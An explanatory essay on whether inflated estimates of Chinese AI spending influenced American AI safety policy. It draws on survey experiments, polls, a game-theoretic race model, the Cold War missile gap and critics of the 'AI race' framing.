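Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested messages about an AI race on 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone first read that analysts believed an arms race was beginning in which the United States and China were "investing billions of dollars". A control group read nothing more. A second group read that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, with a quotation from a leaked White House memo about China's progress. A third group read that racing could lead to catastrophic accidents, with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The last group read the same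 text about accidents, but with the physicist Stephen Hawking's statement that people could also create AI "for the good of the world".

All four groups then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that might worsen the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

| Message | People | Agreed: invest more in military AI | Agreed: cooperate with China |
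|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the introduction | 510 | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| Risk of war (Musk) | 493 | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 492 | 49.7% | 51.2% |

The appeal to stay ahead of China did not raise support for military investment. Only the war-risk message had a statistically detectable effect, and it lowered that support. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the web version of these results, describes the effect as a 27 percent decrease. This is probably the relative fall in the average answer, not a fall in percentage points, because agreement fell by only about three points. On the survey's scale from −2 to 2, the published percentages imply that the average among people who gave an opinion fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, or roughly 30 percent. Much of that fall came from an increase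 in the share who disagreed, from 14 to 20 percent.

The experiment is limited evidence about the effect of spending figures because everyone, including the control group, first read about an arms race and billions of dollars. The questions also covered military investment and cooperation but not whether the government should make companies test their models. In a better test, researchers would tell some people that China spends $70 billion a year on AI, tell others that it spends $8 billion, give the rest no number, and then ask all of them about mandatory testing. No sizeable experiment of this kind seems to exist.

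In the largest recent experiment on AI regulation, run in December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. The proposals differed at random in whether they favored safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally. The experiment did not vary the race message. People chose proposals that favored safety more often, by 12 percentage points. This preference was among the strongest in the United States, but in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favored safety less strongly, which matters because legislators and their advisers mostly come from that group.

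Several polls have asked voters directly about the supposed trade-off between AI safety and staying ahead of China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The firm found much the same a year earlier among 2,299 registered voters. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. The institute campaigns for such standards, but it paired most options with the strongest objection to each. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists and musicians.

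Americans hold these views even though many think China is ahead in AI and many care who leads. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that three times as many people think China is more advanced in AI as think the United States is, although many were unsure. In the same survey, 43 percent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race.

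Most voters appear to want both a lead over China in AI and rules for the technology, and believing that China is ahead has not turned them against regulation. If inflated figures affected safety policy, it was probably because officials were persuaded by them or used them as a respectable reason for what they already wanted to do. Surveys of the public can't show which.

### How a belief about a rival changes safety

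A developer's view of its rivals can affect safety even if no law changes. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple model of this. Each developer has a capability (between 0 and 1 in this example) and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows development, so a developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If the AI is unsafe, the result is a disaster for everyone.

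Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.3, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The follower then has nothing to lose by cutting its safety level, even to zero, which would give it a score of 0.3. The leader can still beat that score with a safety level just under 0.6, because a score is capability minus safety level. The chance of disaster is then about 40 percent. In general, the leader can win with a safety level almost as large as its lead in capability.

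Armstrong and colleagues did not include mistaken beliefs in their model, but such beliefs are easy to add. In the table below, the leader misjudges the follower's capability, while the follower has correct beliefs and responds to the leader's choice.

| What the leader thinks the follower's capability is | Leader's safety level | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
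| 0.7 | 0.2 | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.6 | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | Follower | 0.2 | 80% |

In the model, a leader that overestimates its rival cuts safety for no benefit, because it would have won anyway. An inflated spending figure could therefore do harm without ever appearing in a debate about regulation. But underestimating the rival by 0.2 is worse than overestimating it by the same amount, because the follower can then win with very little safety. This gives some support to preferring a modest overestimate of China, but several of the figures in circulation since 2017 were too high by a factor of ten or more.

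Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information about capabilities tends to increase the danger. Suppose two developers' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither developer knows even its own capability, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If each knows both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

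In this example, though, the damage comes from developers learning their own capability. If each knows its own capability but not its rival's, the average risk is already 67 percent. Learning the rival's capability too leaves that average unchanged, but makes lopsided races safer and close ones more dangerous. Publishing accurate figures for Chinese spending would reassure an American developer, because they show a wide American lead, but publishing accurate comparisons of the models might have the opposite effect.

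In the model, the outcome also depends on who has to obey a safety rule. In a closer race, with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and no rule, the leader can win with a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If a law requires the leader alone to keep a level of 0.5, the follower wins with a level just under 0.3. The risk falls to about 70 percent, but the leader's country loses the race. If both must keep at least 0.5, the follower's best possible score is 0.2, so the leader can win with a level of almost 0.7, and the risk falls to about 30 percent.

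In practice, safety work doesn't always slow development at a fixed rate, and a race may have more than one winner. Spending is only one input to capability, so a leader who knew a rival's exact budget could still misjudge its capability.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 claiming that the United States was falling behind. Obsolete compares this episode with the alarm about Chinese AI. It puts the actual number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had dozens.

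Historians can trace this mistake closely because the government has since declassified the estimates. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut their count to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians also know that Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no large deployment. He kept the flights secret, so he could not use the photographs to answer Kennedy.

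The records also show that the correction had little effect. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The administration expanded its missile programs that spring anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball found that campaign promises and bargaining with the Air Force and Congress explained the number better than any calculation of military need. The false estimate had helped create political commitments that remained after it was corrected.

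Writing about AI in a 2026 anthology from Cambridge University's Bennett School, the war historian Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressure can lock states into a competition as much as real strategic need does. If he is right, correcting a spending figure may change little once budgets, companies and careers depend on the competition.

No comparable records exist for AI. Analysts could count missiles in satellite images, but AI "escapes easy counting" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). They still disagree on how much data center capacity China has, and the Air Force has never published the basis for its $70 billion estimate.

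The American record is just as incomplete. Historians would need the intelligence assessments of Chinese AI that presidents received, the drafts of the 2019 and 2025 executive orders, and notes of meetings between officials and AI companies. A memo that recommended dropping a testing requirement because of a Chinese budget figure would be strong evidence of influence, as would a draft that changed after officials learned the figure was wrong. Much of this material may stay secret for decades, and the companies have no duty to open their files, so the lack of such evidence is a poor reason to conclude that the figures had no influence.

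### The dispute over the race itself

Some critics think the figures are a minor error within a larger one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, calls the idea of a race to a decisive AI advantage a "dangerous fiction". One of his co-authors argues in Transformer that American companies promoted the idea because it helped them win contracts and resist regulation. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading useful applications through the economy. The government had made no concerted effort to gather computing power in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. On this account, Americans risk persuading China to race by acting as if it already were.

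Some of this evidence is already out of date. The article contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but DeepSeek raised about $23 billion later in 2026. The Chinese government has also begun planning a single national network of data centers. That network is for many kinds of users and is not an AGI project, so the article's central claim still holds, though by a smaller margin. The rivalry is also not solely an American invention, since the Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

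Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't dismiss the worry behind the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying it is plausible that the leading country could at some point make its advantage permanent. He mainly disputes whether China is trying to do this now.

Abiri accepts the rivalry for the sake of argument and asks whether deregulation would make a country safer. Deregulation could help only if leads in AI last, if rules slow developers down substantially, and if the extra speed protects the country more than the rules would have. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. On the second, he relies heavily on studies that found environmental regulation usually did little harm to competitiveness. Those studies are useful evidence, but carmakers have years to adapt to an emissions standard, while an AI developer's lead may last only months.

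Abiri's case against the third assumption is better. Without security rules, the near-term risks are cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. Later, AI models could help small groups make biological weapons, and developers might eventually lose control of their systems. A country's own models can cause all of these harms, so being ahead of China offers little protection against them. But Abiri overstates the risk when he claims that deregulation "guarantees" the loss of control, because a company might test its models carefully even if no law requires it.

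The best reply to both critics is that Chinese models are close behind American ones, so China is still a rival even if a spending figure was inflated. Abiri's own evidence that the gap has narrowed supports this reply, because a small lead is easy to lose.

It can also be reasonable for a government to prepare for a stronger rival than it can prove exists. Chinese military budgets are secret, ByteDance publishes no full accounts, and in the race model an underestimate can do more damage than an equal overestimate. But what AI systems might do is at least as uncertain as what China spends, and the same caution would be a reason to test them.

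Some safety rules do slow AI developers down. SB 1047 could have kept a finished model off the market, and the approval system in Senator Schiff's bill could delay every major release. Supporters of such rules should admit this and argue that the delay is worth it. The objection that rules cause delay is much weaker against SB 53 or the reporting duty in Biden's order, though opponents attacked both with the same warnings about China.

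How much a delay of a few months matters depends on what AI becomes. Amadori and colleagues describe three common expectations. If the first country to build superintelligence can control it and dominate all others, even a short delay could be disastrous. If nobody can control it, winning the race is worthless. If AI mainly replaces human labor without overturning the balance of power, losing the lead means losing sales and some influence. People who disagree about these possibilities would still disagree even with perfect figures for Chinese spending.

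Those who want to race China also need a plan for using a lead. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose comment Obsolete reprinted, asks what the United States would do with AGI in the year or so before China caught up. One good answer is to use the time to make its systems safe. In the race model, a larger lead allows a higher safety level, which is an argument for chip export controls and perhaps for faster data center construction. It is a weak argument for repealing safety rules, because American developers also compete with each other, and one may not slow down unless a rule requires all of them to.
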